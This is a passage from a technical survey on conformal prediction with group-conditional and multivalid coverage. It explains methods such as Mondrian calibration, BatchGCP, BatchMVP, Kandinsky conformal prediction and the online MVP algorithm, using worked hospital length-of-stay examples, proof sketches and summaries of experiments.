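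Even k = 2 is generally hard to achieve for individual records, because α(x)² is the chance that two independent patients with the same record x are both misses, and the data contain only one patient per record. Lee and Ren instead use neighbourhoods of records, or weights that decrease with distance. Their algorithm draws neighbourhoods at random, assigns two calibration patients to each, and checks whether both fall in the neighbourhood and are misses. It then chooses the smallest threshold that keeps the weighted share of these double misses, plus a small correction, at or below α². The guarantee holds at any sample size and for any distribution, with an estimated scaling factor for the weights.

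The share of neighbourhoods with a miss rate of at least r is at most (α/r)^k. For α = 0.1 and a miss rate of at least 20%, this limit is a quarter when k = 2 and an eighth when k = 3, compared with a half under marginal coverage. But the guarantee doesn't identify the neighbourhoods that fall short, and they could all be in the same part of the population. The method also uses one threshold for all patients. If the score ignores how hard a patient is to predict, the method can reduce the miss rate for hard-to-predict patients only by widening everyone's sets. However, Lee and Ren found that when ordinary conformal sets already had even coverage, their method's sets were about the same size.

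### Missed rounds as a group

Conditional coverage has no counterpart on an arbitrary online sequence, because the prediction set in a single round either contains the outcome or misses it. The δ-share requirement does carry over, and means that coverage must be at least 1 − α in every collection of rounds that makes up at least a share δ of the run. A simple counting argument shows how restrictive this requirement is.

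Suppose a share m of the rounds are misses. After the run, anyone with the log can put all the missed rounds into one group. If m is at least δ, the group is large enough for the requirement to apply, and its coverage is zero. If m is smaller than δ, they can add covered rounds until the group reaches a share of δ. Its miss rate is then m/δ, which is at most α only if m ≤ αδ. Apart from rounding, meeting the requirement therefore takes overall coverage of at least 1 − αδ. This is the same simple solution as for random data, but here the counting argument is enough to show that nothing else works.

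An algorithm with exactly 90% coverage over 10,000 rounds misses in 1,000 of them, and coverage among those 1,000 is zero however good the algorithm is. Finding a badly covered group by searching the log therefore means little unless someone could have named the group beforehand.

A group therefore needs a rule that the hospital can check before it knows the outcome. "Patients with three or more chronic illnesses on admission" qualifies, but "patients whose stay the model predicted poorly" doesn't. The rule may use past results, such as whether the previous patient was a miss. Groups defined by the outcome itself are a separate case. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, with exchangeable data and a few fixed outcome classes, a method can guarantee coverage within each class, because the classes don't depend on which cases are misses.

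The hospital has to choose the rules that define groups, or at least a limited class of them, before the run begins, even if a nurse can check each rule on admission. Every record is unique, so someone could otherwise define a group by listing the dates of birth and blood values of the 1,000 missed patients. A nurse could check those details on admission, but only someone who already knew the outcomes could have written the list.

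## How is coverage guaranteed group by group from a fixed calibration set?

Once the hospital has fixed its list of groups, it can use a calibration set of past patients to choose thresholds that achieve the target coverage in every group. The methods are simplest when past and new patients are exchangeable.

### Separate calibration for each group

If no patient belongs to two groups, the hospital can run split conformal prediction once per group, using only that group's calibration patients. This guarantees coverage in each group because exchangeable patients are also exchangeable within their group. Vovk and colleagues introduced this method in 2003. It is called Mondrian conformal prediction, after the painter's grids of separate rectangles.

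In the earlier example, a shared threshold of 4 days gave hard patients 20% coverage. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 calibration patients from that population, 100 of them hard. The threshold for hard patients is now the 91st smallest of their own 100 errors, or about 18 days. The threshold for easy patients is the 811th smallest of their 900 errors, which is below 4 days, so their intervals shrink a little. Both groups get 90% coverage.

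The drawback is that each threshold is computed from fewer patients, so its true coverage varies more from one calibration list to another. The standard deviation is about 1 percentage point for the easy patients and 3 points for the hard ones.

Separate calibration also works for graded losses. Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, simulated three equally common groups with a maximum loss of 4 and a target of 0.5. With one shared threshold, the average loss was 0.497 overall but 1.091 in the hardest group. With separate thresholds, the average loss was close to 0.5 in every group.

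Overlapping groups are harder to handle. The hospital could calibrate separately for each combination of group memberships, called a cell, but k overlapping groups can produce up to 2^k cells, as Wen, Simeone and Xing (2026) note in *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee*. Ten groups could give 1,024 cells, more than the hospital's 1,000 calibration patients, and any cell with too few patients gets an infinite threshold.

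### The largest threshold among a patient's groups

Barber and colleagues' rule gives each patient the largest of her groups' thresholds, without dividing patients into cells. Every group then has at least 90% coverage, because no member's threshold is below the group's own.

The rule often overcovers. Suppose the hospital lists three groups: all patients, emergency patients, and patients aged 80 or over. Suppose also that only age affects how hard a stay is to predict, and that the four types of patient are equally common.

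| Patients | Errors range evenly over | Threshold needed for 90% | Maximum rule's threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 80, planned | 0–10 days | 9 | 16 | 100% |
| Under 80, emergency | 0–10 days | 9 | 16 | 100% |
| 80 or over, planned | 0–20 days | 18 | 18 | 90% |
| 80 or over, emergency | 0–20 days | 18 | 18 | 90% |

The threshold for emergency patients is 16 days because the group includes both younger and older patients. At 16 days, the intervals cover all of the younger patients and 80% of the older ones, which averages to 90%. The group of all patients has the same threshold for the same reason. A younger patient therefore gets an interval 78% wider than she needs, and overall coverage is 95%.

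The maximum rule can still produce smaller sets than splitting into cells. Aldirawi and Guo simulated cases with three yes-or-no labels, which gives eight possible answers. They used four groups, one for each positive label and one for cases with no positive label, and set a target miss rate of 10%. With 100 calibration cases, a single threshold missed 12.1% of the rarest group. A version of the maximum rule missed 6.2%, and its sets averaged 4.59 of the eight answers. Calibrating all eight cells separately missed 0.5%, but its sets averaged 6.30 answers.

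### Adding up group adjustments

A less wasteful approach gives each group G(j) a number β(j) and sets a patient's threshold to the sum of the numbers for her groups:

q(x) = β(1)·1{x in G(1)} + … + β(k)·1{x in G(k)},

where 1{x in G} is 1 for members of G and 0 for everyone else. The hospital chooses the β values that minimise the total pinball loss on the calibration set. This is quantile regression, an old statistical method. The minimum has the right coverage in every group, for the following reason.

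1. Raising β(j) slightly raises the threshold by the same amount for every member of G(j) and changes nothing for other patients.
2. As in ACI, the slope of a patient's pinball loss is α if the set covers her and −(1 − α) if it misses her.
3. The slope of the total loss in β(j) is therefore α × (number of patients in G(j)) − (number of misses in G(j)).
4. At the minimum, this slope is zero for every j. The share of misses in each group is then exactly α.

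The groups can overlap, because a patient's miss counts in the equation of each group she belongs to. If the groups are disjoint, the problem separates into computing one quantile per group, which is Mondrian calibration without its small-sample correction.

The pinball loss has a corner, and so no defined slope, where a score equals its threshold. With continuous scores, a fit with k coefficients has at most k scores equal to their thresholds. If the hospital counts those patients as covered, the number of misses in each group of n patients is between αn − k and αn.

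In the example, the fit sets a base threshold of 9 days for everyone, then adds 0 days for emergencies and 9 days for patients aged 80 or over. The resulting thresholds match those in the table's third column.

The fit works less well when difficulty doesn't add up this way. Suppose the errors of emergency patients aged 80 or over range up to 40 days instead of 20. The fit then covers only 80% of them and 80% of the younger planned patients, but everyone in the other two types. Coverage still averages 90% in each listed group. To get 90% coverage for older emergency patients, the hospital has to list them as a separate group.

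The hospital should also list all patients as a group, because 90% coverage in each of the other groups does not guarantee 90% overall. Suppose it lists only emergencies and patients aged 80 or over, and a third of its patients are in both groups, a third only in the first, and a third only in the second. If coverage is 100% for patients in both groups and 80% for the rest, each group has 90% coverage but overall coverage is 86.7%.

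Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, call this method BatchGCP. Their version can start from any existing threshold function and add the group adjustments to it. The hospital solves one convex optimisation problem and then uses the same coefficients for every new patient. (Online methods can update such coefficients after each case.)

### Correct coverage at each threshold

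BatchGCP balances misses across a whole group, regardless of which thresholds its members received. In the modified example, emergency patients with the lower threshold have 100% coverage and those with the higher one have 80%. Multivalid coverage rules out this difference because it also requires the target coverage among group members who share a threshold.

Jung and colleagues' second algorithm, BatchMVP, repairs such errors one at a time:

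1. Round all thresholds to a grid of values.
2. For every pair of a group and a threshold value, multiply the share of patients in the pair by the square of its coverage error. Pick the pair with the largest result.
3. Shift the threshold for the patients in that pair to the grid value that brings their coverage closest to the target.
4. Repeat until the sum of these products over threshold values is at most a tolerance ε for every group.

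If the scores are not too concentrated and the grid is fine enough, each repair lowers the average pinball loss by at least a fixed amount. The loss can't go below zero, so the algorithm eventually stops. When it does, a pair that contains a share p of all patients has a coverage error of at most √(ε/p) on the data the algorithm used. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 percentage points for a pair with a tenth of the patients and 32 points for a pair with a hundredth.

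Jung and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated data with 20 overlapping groups, each adding a different amount of noise, and 15,000 calibration cases. Over 50 runs with a 90% target, BatchGCP's coverage was almost exactly 90% in every group, and BatchMVP's was within about 1 percentage point of the target. The maximum rule overcovered nearly every group. BatchGCP's coverage at each threshold level was also nearly as good as BatchMVP's, although BatchGCP doesn't guarantee coverage at each level.

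Both algorithms again had nearly exact group coverage on census data, where the task was to predict income and the groups were defined by race and sex. This time BatchMVP was clearly better at separate threshold levels. It needed about 11 repairs on average for California, compared with 46 on the simulated data. The theoretical limits on repairs and sample size are far larger than these runs needed.

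### Including the new patient in the fit

BatchGCP's equations hold for the calibration patients, but the hospital needs coverage for the next patient, whose data didn't affect the coefficients. With many groups, the fit adapts to chance features of the calibration set and undercovers new cases. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found notable undercoverage in simulations with one coefficient for every 10 or 20 calibration cases. For a hospital with 1,000 calibration patients, that ratio would mean 50 to 100 groups.

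Their solution is to put the new patient into the fit. Her true score is unknown, so the method tries each possible answer y:

1. Compute the score that y would give her.
2. Add her to the n calibration patients with that score, and refit the coefficients on all n + 1.
3. Include y in the prediction set if its score is at most her refitted threshold.

When y is the true answer, the fit treats all n + 1 exchangeable patients identically. By the slope argument, it misses at most a share α of the members of each group. If the new patient belongs to the group, she is equally likely to be any of those members, so her set misses the true answer with probability at most α. This is the ranking argument for split conformal prediction, with a regression in place of the overall rank. If the only group is all patients, the method gives exactly the split conformal set.

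The coverage in each group is at least 1 − α at any sample size, with no assumption about the distribution. If the scores are continuous, it is at most

1 − α + k / ((n + 1) × the group's share).

With 20 groups and 10,000 calibration patients, coverage for a group containing a tenth of the population lies between 90% and 92%. A randomised version achieves exactly 90%. If there are at least n + 1 coefficients and the group memberships differ enough, the fit can pass through every score for any candidate answer. The prediction set then contains every possible answer, as the impossibility results suggest.

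The guarantee also holds under some changes in case mix. If the list of groups includes both all patients and emergencies, coverage stays at or above 90% when emergencies become twice as common relative to other patients, provided nothing changes within either type.

This takes more computing than BatchGCP, which needs only one fit for all new patients. Wen and colleagues estimate that one fit takes on the order of n^(3/2) × k² operations for n calibration patients and k groups, or about 400 million for 10,000 patients and 20 groups. Gibbs and colleagues found a way to avoid a separate fit for every candidate answer, but each new patient still requires a new optimisation.

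### Guarantees on average and for one calibration set

The methods also differ in what their probabilities refer to.

| Method | Coverage in each group | The guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|
| Separate calibration (disjoint groups) | At least 1 − α | On average over calibration sets |
| Maximum rule | At least 1 − α, often far more | On average over calibration sets |
| Refitting with the new patient | At least 1 − α | On average over calibration sets |
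| BatchGCP | 1 − α, up to an error | With high probability for the set at hand |
| BatchMVP | 1 − α at each threshold too, up to an error | With high probability for the set at hand |

A hospital that keeps using one calibration set would prefer a high-probability guarantee, but the error terms in these guarantees can be large. Jung and colleagues' bound for BatchGCP shrinks like n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about 16 times as many patients. For the same kind of fit, *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) proves a bound that shrinks like n^(−1/2), the fastest rate any method can achieve, so halving it takes only four times as many.

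Even the better bound is loose, so it is more informative about how the error scales than about how large it is. With 10,000 calibration patients, a group that makes up a tenth of the population, and 95% confidence, one term of the bound alone is 27 percentage points. If the hospital instead calibrated that group's 1,000 patients separately, the standard deviation of the group's true coverage would be about 1 point.

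### Groups that depend on the answer

The hospital may also want 90% coverage among patients who end up staying more than two weeks. It can't identify these patients on admission, but it can tell whether a candidate length of stay y is more than two weeks. Kandinsky conformal prediction uses this by defining groups as sets of pairs (x, y). Its threshold q(x, y) is a sum of group adjustments, and its prediction set contains every y with s(x, y) ≤ q(x, y).

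Suppose the forecast is 6 days, and the fitted threshold is 3 days for short stays and 12 for long ones. The prediction set is then 3 to 9 days, plus anything above 14 days and up to 18. The slope argument still applies because the calibration set includes the true lengths of stay, so each patient's group is known. Bairaktari and colleagues also give a version that refits with each new patient. Its error, averaged over calibration sets, shrinks like 1/n, but it requires much more computation.

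The method can handle groups that are recorded for past cases but hidden for new ones. It replaces the 0-or-1 membership indicator with the probability of belonging to the group, given x and y. The theorem assumes these probabilities are known, but in practice a model has to estimate them. In a test on incomes in 31 US states, with the state hidden, the method had the smallest average coverage error across states. In a test on toxic online comments, with 16 groups defined by the demographic attributes mentioned and by whether the comment was toxic, it did best once there were more than 500 calibration comments per group on average. With 250, calibrating toxic and non-toxic comments separately did better.

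All of these methods adjust a threshold on a fixed score. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* that adjusting the threshold can change a set's size but not its shape. For example, if the hospital forecasts both length of stay and cost, and its score gives elliptical sets, a new threshold enlarges the ellipse but can't rotate it. Their method chooses the shape during calibration to reduce the squared coverage error across groups. It needs to know group membership only for the calibration cases.

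### Graded losses with overlapping groups

Aldirawi and Guo compared two ways to handle overlapping groups that may depend on the answer, using a loss that depends on how far the prediction set is from the truth. If the loss is bounded and never increases as the prediction set grows, both methods keep each group's average loss at or below its target, on average over calibration sets.

The union method calibrates a separate set for each group, using only candidate answers that belong to the group, and deploys the union of these sets. For ordinary coverage with groups that depend only on x, this is the maximum rule. The direct method calculates the loss of the whole deployed set. It finds the cut-off that each group needs and uses the largest for all groups. It can also adjust the scores beforehand with offsets fitted on separate data.

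The union method can overestimate its loss. Consider three ordered labels, 0, 1 and 2, with a loss equal to the squared distance from the true label to the nearest label in the set, or 4 if the set is empty. One group contains the cases whose true label is 0 or 2, and the other contains those whose true label is 1 or 2. Suppose the true label is 0 but only label 1 has a low enough score. During calibration for the first group, label 1 isn't eligible, so the set is empty and the loss is 4. The deployed union contains label 1, so the actual loss is 1. Because of this overestimate, the union method produces larger sets than necessary.

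Aldirawi and Guo simulated this setting 600 times at each of several sample sizes, with a target loss of 0.10. With 6,400 cases, the union sets contained 2.870 labels on average, and the loss in the worse group was only 0.055. The direct method with fitted offsets had an average set size of 2.740 and a loss of 0.088.

Other simulations used three yes-or-no labels, and the loss was the number of labels on which the closest answer in the set was wrong. A third comparison used 2,428 retinal images graded from 0 to 4 for diabetic eye disease, split randomly 200 times into calibration and test images. The table gives the average number of answers per set.

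| Setting | Union | Direct, no offsets | Direct, fitted offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three yes-or-no labels, groups defined by the labels | 1.579 | 1.313 | 1.157 |
| Three yes-or-no labels, groups defined by the inputs | 1.321 | 1.325 | 1.688 |
| Retinal images, groups defined by the grade | 2.322 | 2.518 | 3.57 to 4.99 |

In the first row, the direct method uses slack that the union method leaves. With a target loss of 0.5, the worst group's loss was 0.362 for the union method and just under 0.5 for both direct versions. When groups depend only on the inputs, every candidate answer is eligible in each of a case's groups, so that slack disappears and fitting offsets only makes the sets larger.

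On the retinal images, the union method was also somewhat conservative, but the direct method was more so because it used one cut-off for everyone. The group with severe disease needed a very high cut-off. For healthy eyes, that cut-off made the prediction sets larger than necessary and reduced the average loss to 0.002, far below the target of 0.1. Aldirawi and Guo could not verify how the classifier's training images had been selected or whether the images came from different patients, so the figures describe this collection and may not carry over to new patients.

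Small groups also affect the two methods differently. When the direct method used three quarters of its calibration data to fit offsets, the severe group had too few images left for a finite cut-off in 98% of the splits. Nearly every image then got all five grades, and the average set size was 4.99. With the same share of data used for fitting, the union method gave the widest sets only where the severe grades were involved, and its average set size was 3.77.

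## How does multivalid prediction protect groups against an adversary?

The methods that use a fixed calibration set assume that past and new patients are exchangeable. A hospital can't assume this if it opens a new ward or if an epidemic changes who arrives. ACI works on any sequence, but it guarantees coverage only over all patients together. Running a separate copy of ACI for each group wouldn't be enough, because an emergency patient aged 80 or over belongs to two groups and would get two thresholds, with no rule for combining them.

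*Online Multivalid Learning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that handles overlapping groups against an adversary. The adversary is an imagined opponent who sees everything the method has done so far and then decides how to draw the next patient and outcome. The approach came from the study of calibration, which concerns predicted probabilities rather than prediction sets.

### From multicalibration to prediction sets

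Probability forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as predicted. For example, it should rain on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, showed that a predictor can be calibrated for a group and still be wrong about its members. Suppose half of the loan applicants in a community are certain to repay and the other half are certain to default. A predictor that gives everyone in the community a 50% chance of repaying is calibrated for the community, but it rates the applicants who are certain to repay no higher than those who are certain to default.

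Multicalibration requires calibration within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. For every listed group S and every predicted value v,

average of (v − true probability), over members of S who were given the prediction v, is close to 0.

The formal definition sets a tolerance and exempts a small share of each group. If reliable applicants are one of the listed groups, predicting 50% for all of them violates this condition. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly finds a group and a predicted value where the average outcome is too far from the prediction, and corrects those predictions. BatchMVP corrects thresholds in a similar way.

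Coverage fits into this framework with one substitution, which Hu, Luo and colleagues (2025) set out in *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties*. For a probability or a mean, the quantity that should average to zero is the prediction minus the outcome. For the 1 − α quantile of the scores, it is

1{score ≤ threshold} − (1 − α),

which equals α for a covered case and −(1 − α) for a miss. If this averages to zero for every group and every threshold, coverage is on target for every group and every threshold. That is multivalid coverage.

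The first prediction intervals of this kind were built indirectly, from estimates of variance. *Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2020) extended multicalibration to variances, assuming independent draws from one distribution. This is harder than for means because the variance of a pooled group is not generally the average of its subgroups' variances. Suppose one kind of patient always has outcome 0 and another kind always has outcome 1. The true variance is 0 for each kind, but 1/4 when equal numbers of the two are pooled, so even a perfect variance predictor would fail a test that compared its predictions with the pooled variance. The paper therefore compares only cases that have the same predicted mean and the same predicted variance.

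Chebyshev's inequality then turns these predictions into intervals that are valid in every group. The intervals are wide because the inequality has to hold for any distribution of outcomes. With a 90% target, an interval based on the variance extends 3.16 standard deviations on either side of the mean, although 1.64 would be enough for normally distributed outcomes. Using the fourth moment instead reduces the 3.16 to 2.34 when outcomes are normal.

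Gupta and colleagues aimed for the right coverage directly, without assuming that the data come from one distribution. Their algorithm chose both endpoints of each interval, which required solving an exponentially large linear program in every round. In 2022, Bastani and colleagues made the idea practical with MVP (MultiValid Prediction), an algorithm that instead chooses a single threshold on a conformal score.

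### Coverage in every bucket

MVP divides the range of possible thresholds into m equal buckets. If errors never exceed 30 days and m = 5, each bucket is six days wide. For a group G and a bucket i, let n(G, i) be the number of rounds in which the patient belonged to G and the threshold was in bucket i. Multivalid coverage means that for every G and every i,

|share of those n(G, i) rounds covered − (1 − α)| ≤ a bound that shrinks as n(G, i) grows.

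Multivalid coverage is the same as group-conditional coverage when there is only one bucket, and the same as threshold-calibrated coverage when the only group contains everyone. Ramalingam and colleagues describe threshold-calibrated coverage as group-conditional coverage where the rounds with each threshold value form a group.

The all-or-nothing rule violates this condition. With a 90% target, its coverage is 100% in the top bucket, where it predicts full sets, and 0% in the bottom bucket, where it predicts empty sets. These errors of 10 and 90 percentage points do not shrink as the run gets longer.

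The number of buckets determines how much mixing the definition permits. A method could alternate between thresholds of 6 days and just under 12 days, both in the second bucket, and reach 90% on average. With 40 buckets, each is only 0.75 days wide, so this kind of mixing hardly matters. But more buckets mean fewer rounds in each, which makes coverage less precise.

### One round of MVP

When a patient arrives, MVP does the following:

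1. List the groups she belongs to.
2. For each of her groups G and each bucket i, look up the count n(G, i) and the running coverage error V(G, i). This error is the number of covered rounds minus (1 − α) × n(G, i), so it is positive if the group has too much coverage in that bucket and negative if it has too little.
3. For each bucket, add up a weighted error over her groups:

   C(i) = sum over her groups of [exp(ηV/f(n)) − exp(−ηV/f(n))] / f(n).

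Here η is a small constant, and f(n) grows like √n times a logarithmic factor. Bastani and colleagues allow a family of choices for f, including f(n) = √(n + 1) × ln(n + 2).
4. If C(i) is positive for every bucket, use a threshold of 0. If it is negative for every bucket, use the largest possible threshold.
5. Otherwise, find two adjacent buckets, i and i + 1, where C has opposite signs or is zero in at least one. With probability |C(i+1)| / (|C(i)| + |C(i+1)|), set the threshold slightly below the edge between them, which puts it in bucket i. With the remaining probability, set it exactly on the edge, which puts it in bucket i + 1.
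6. When the outcome arrives, update n and V for each of her groups in the bucket used.

Suppose the hospital has two groups, emergency patients and patients aged 80 or over, with five buckets and a 90% target. The next patient belongs to both groups. These are the records so far, with η = 0.18:

| Bucket | Emergency: covered / rounds | V | 80 or over: covered / rounds | V | C × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
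| 1 (0–6 days) | 38 / 50 | −7 | 13 / 20 | −5 | −12.1 |
| 2 (6–12 days) | 184 / 200 | +4 | 62 / 80 | −10 | −2.0 |
| 3 (12–18 days) | 93 / 100 | +3 | 112 / 120 | +4 | +1.0 |
| 4 (18–24 days) | 29 / 30 | +2 | 57 / 60 | +3 | +3.0 |
| 5 (24–30 days) | 10 / 10 | +1 | 20 / 20 | +2 | +8.9 |

In bucket 2, emergency patients have had slightly too much coverage and older patients have had too little. For the emergency group, f(200) is 75.3, and the group adds 0.00025 to C(2). For the older group, f(80) is 39.7, and the group adds −0.00229. The older group's term is larger in size because its error is larger and comes from fewer rounds, so C(2) is negative.

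C changes sign between buckets 2 and 3, which meet at 12 days. MVP stays in bucket 2 with probability 1.0 / (2.0 + 1.0), or one third, by using a threshold just under 12 days. With probability two thirds, it uses a threshold of exactly 12 days.

The patient's prediction set is practically the same either way, but the random draw decides which bucket records the result. Suppose the draw picks exactly 12 days and her forecast is off by 5 days. The set covers her, so V in bucket 3 rises by 0.1 for both groups, to 3.1 and 4.1. If the forecast had been off by 15 days, both values would have fallen by 0.9.

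In this example, C is almost proportional to V/f(n)², because the exponents are tiny. If ηV/f(n) grows well above 1 for some group, the exponential makes it dominate the sum, and MVP corrects that group's coverage first.

Apart from the extremes of 0 and 30 days, MVP only uses thresholds at or just below the edges between buckets. If the right threshold for everyone is 9 days, it mostly alternates between 6 days and just under 12, both in bucket 2. The hospital would therefore want many more than five buckets in practice. The extra buckets add little computation, because each round only requires a pass through the buckets for the patient's own groups.

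### How fast the errors shrink

Bastani and colleagues proved that the expected value of the largest |V(G, i)| / f(n(G, i)), taken over all pairs of a group G and a bucket i, is at most some number c. A pair with n rounds then has a coverage error of at most about c × f(n)/n, which shrinks like 1/√n up to logarithmic factors.

This 1/√n bound improves on Gupta and colleagues' bound, which shrinks like √T/n over T rounds. Ignoring constants, if a pair has 100 of 10,000 rounds, the older bound is 1, which gives no guarantee for that pair, while the newer bound is 0.1.

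With |G| groups and m buckets, the constant c grows like √(|G|m × ln(|G|m)). Adding up the terms in the proof gives a c of about 29 for two groups and five buckets. A single group-bucket pair would then need roughly 24 million rounds to bring the guaranteed error below 10 percentage points. MVP does far better than this in experiments, so the theorem is mainly useful for showing how the error scales.

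Bastani and colleagues describe a simpler version of MVP that leaves out the division by f(n). Its error bound is of order √(T × ln(|G|m))/n, which grows much more slowly with the number of groups and buckets but shrinks more slowly for pairs with few rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms of n, the simpler version has the better bound for any pair with more than a share 1/(|G|m) of all rounds. With 20 groups, 40 buckets and 20,000 rounds, the threshold is 25 rounds. Bastani and colleagues believe that the original version's poor dependence on |G| and m is an artefact of their analysis, and the two versions performed similarly in their tests.

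### Why the scores must be spread out

The number c also includes a term that depends on how concentrated the scores are. To see why, suppose every patient's error is exactly 12 days. Any threshold below 12 days misses everyone, and any threshold of 12 days or more covers everyone. Coverage is then 0% in buckets 1 and 2 and 100% in buckets 3 to 5, so no choice of thresholds can give 90% in any bucket.

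The theorem therefore assumes smoothness, which means that, given the past and the patient's record, the score has a probability of at most ρ of falling in any window as wide as the gap between the two thresholds in step 5. That gap is 1/(rm) of the full range, where the hospital chooses r. With m = 5 and r = 1,000, the gap is 0.006 days, or about nine minutes. The bound on c then includes an extra term, ρT. A larger r shortens the window and reduces ρ without increasing the computing time or the rest of the bound.

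A sequence of patients and outcomes that is fixed in advance has no randomness, so ρ = 1 and the bound is useless. The hospital can solve this by adding a little random noise to each score. If the noise is drawn uniformly from −0.05 to 0.05 days, errors of exactly 12 days spread over about two and a half hours. A threshold of 12 days then covers half of the patients, and one just under 18 days covers all of them. Both thresholds are in bucket 3, so using the first for a fifth of patients and the second for the rest gives 90% coverage. With r = 10 million, ρ is at most 0.000006, so ρT is only 0.06 after 10,000 rounds. The drawback is that the noise randomly moves the ends of each prediction interval by up to 0.05 days.

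Smoothness matters even more if one measures coverage at each exact threshold instead of in buckets. In *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses*, Hu, Schneider and Wu (2026) show that if an algorithm picks its predictions from a fixed finite list, and the scores all fall between two neighbouring values on that list, then each value covers either all of the scores or none. Their proof is for the median, but the same argument works for a 90% target. This can happen even when the scores are perfectly continuous, because it depends on how concentrated they are compared with the spacing of the list.

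### Why MVP works

The proof tracks a single number, called a surrogate loss, that is large whenever any pair has poor coverage:

L = sum over all groups and buckets of [exp(ηV/f(n)) + exp(−ηV/f(n))].

Each pair contributes 2 at the start, so L begins at 2|G|m. A large coverage error in either direction makes one of the exponentials large, so ln(L)/η is always at least the largest |V|/f(n). To bound the coverage errors, it is therefore enough to show that L can't grow much.

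1. In each round, V changes only for the patient's groups in the bucket that MVP used. It rises by α if the set covers her and falls by 1 − α if it doesn't.
2. To a first approximation, L changes by η × (change in V) × C(i), where i is the bucket used.
3. The two thresholds in step 5 of the algorithm are so close that they have nearly the same chance of covering the patient. The expected change in V is therefore nearly the same for both, whatever chance the adversary picks. The random draw makes the expected value of C zero. In the example, 1/3 × (−2.0) + 2/3 × 1.0 = 0. So the expected first-order change in L is zero too, apart from a small amount due to the gap between the thresholds, which smoothness limits to a multiple of ρ.
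4. If C is negative for every bucket, MVP uses the largest threshold. This is sure to cover the patient, so V rises where C is negative, and the first-order change lowers L. If C is positive for every bucket, a threshold of 0 almost always misses, which has the same effect.
5. The remaining second-order terms are proportional to η²/f(n)². Summing 1/f(n)² over all n gives a finite number K, which is about 3.4 for the f used here. However long the run, these terms add at most 2η²K|G|m to ln(L).

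Combining these steps and dividing by η gives

c ≤ ln(2|G|m)/η + 2ηK|G|m + ρT.

A larger η reduces the first term and increases the second. Balancing them gives the √(|G|m × ln(|G|m)) in the theorem. Step 5 also shows why f includes a logarithm. If f(n) were just √(n + 1), the sum of 1/f(n)² would keep growing with the length of the run.

The third step requires that the adversary can't predict the random draw, though the adversary may know all the records and even the probabilities of one third and two thirds. Gupta and colleagues note that ordinary calibration also needs randomness, since Oakes proved in 1985 that no deterministic forecaster can stay calibrated against every adversary.

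Gupta and colleagues' earlier proof used the same kind of surrogate loss, but relied on an imaginary game in which the adversary reveals its distribution first. If the hospital knew the distribution, it could pick a threshold with almost the right coverage. The minimax theorem then implies that some randomised strategy does equally well without knowing it. Finding that strategy was the hard part for two-sided intervals, but with a single threshold, the sign change between adjacent buckets provides it directly.

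### Experiments from 2022

Bastani and colleagues tested MVP with 40 buckets and a 90% target. They ran one simulation for 100 trials of 20,000 rounds each. Each case had 300 features, ten of them yes-or-no. Each yes-or-no feature defined two groups, the cases with it and the cases without it, for a total of 20 overlapping groups that each held about half of the cases. One of these ten features added noise with a variance of 3.0 to the outcome, and the other nine each added noise with a variance of 0.1.

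Split conformal prediction covered too many cases in the low-noise half and too few in the high-noise half. The maximum rule overcovered every group except the noisy one. MVP's coverage was on target for all 20 groups, and its intervals were narrower than the maximum rule's in every group. Its coverage also varied little between trials, with the middle half of the figures for each group within 0.21 percentage points of the median.

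The second test predicted the incomes of Californians from census data, with five groups defined by race and two by sex. There were 100 trials, each with about 19,600 test cases, and all the methods used the first 1,000 to get started. Split conformal prediction again undercovered some groups and overcovered others. The maximum rule significantly overcovered three groups. MVP reached the target coverage in all seven groups, with narrower intervals than either of the other methods.

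Bastani and colleagues then calibrated on data from California and made predictions for Pennsylvania, without giving the methods any information about the change in population. Over 50 trials, split conformal prediction covered significantly more than 90% of people. MVP came very close to 90% and had narrower intervals. They didn't report coverage by group for this test.

In the experiment with noise added to stock returns, where ACI undercovered most of the 20 groups of trading days, MVP's median coverage over 20 trials was close to 90% in every group, including the smallest, which had one day in 20. On the original returns, ACI's overall coverage was slightly closer to the target than MVP's, but its thresholds fluctuated more.

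In a test on 30,000 ImageNet photographs, the extra guarantees made the prediction sets only slightly larger. A standard conformal method for image classification averaged 2.05 labels per set with 90.5% coverage, and MVP averaged 2.14 with 90.2%.

The group results average over all the thresholds used within each group, so they are evidence for group-conditional coverage rather than the full multivalid guarantee. The best evidence for coverage at each threshold is the experiment with steadily rising scores, where MVP's thresholds followed the scores closely. The evidence is also limited because the stock noise was artificial and the simulated cases were independent draws. Only the stock and rising-score experiments came close to the adversarial conditions MVP was designed for.

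### Could another method do better?

For a single group and bucket, Bastani and colleagues argue that the 1/√n rate is the best possible. Even if every patient had exactly a 90% chance of coverage, the share covered among 400 patients would typically differ from 90% by about 1.5 points. ACI's overall coverage converges faster, but it does so by offsetting misses with wide sets, which the threshold requirement is meant to restrict.

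Recent lower bounds concern a different measure of error. Most of this work is about predicting the probability of a yes-or-no event. In that setting, the error for each predicted value is the absolute difference between the sum of the predictions and the number of events, over the rounds with that prediction. The measure adds up these errors over all predicted values.

A simple argument suggests how large this total should be. Suppose a forecaster knows the true probability in each round and rounds it to one of m values. Rounding adds an error of up to about T/m over T rounds. Each value is used about T/m times, so random variation adds about √(T/m) per value, or √(mT) in total. The best choice is m = T^(1/3), which makes both terms about T^(2/3). With a million rounds, the forecaster would use 100 values and have a total error of around 20,000.

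A forecaster can do slightly better than this by deviating from the true probabilities so that errors cancel. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) gives the best known bounds without groups, listed in the first row of the table below. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) shows that such deviations don't help once there are enough groups. The table ignores logarithmic factors.

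| Groups | Total error is at least | Total error achieved |
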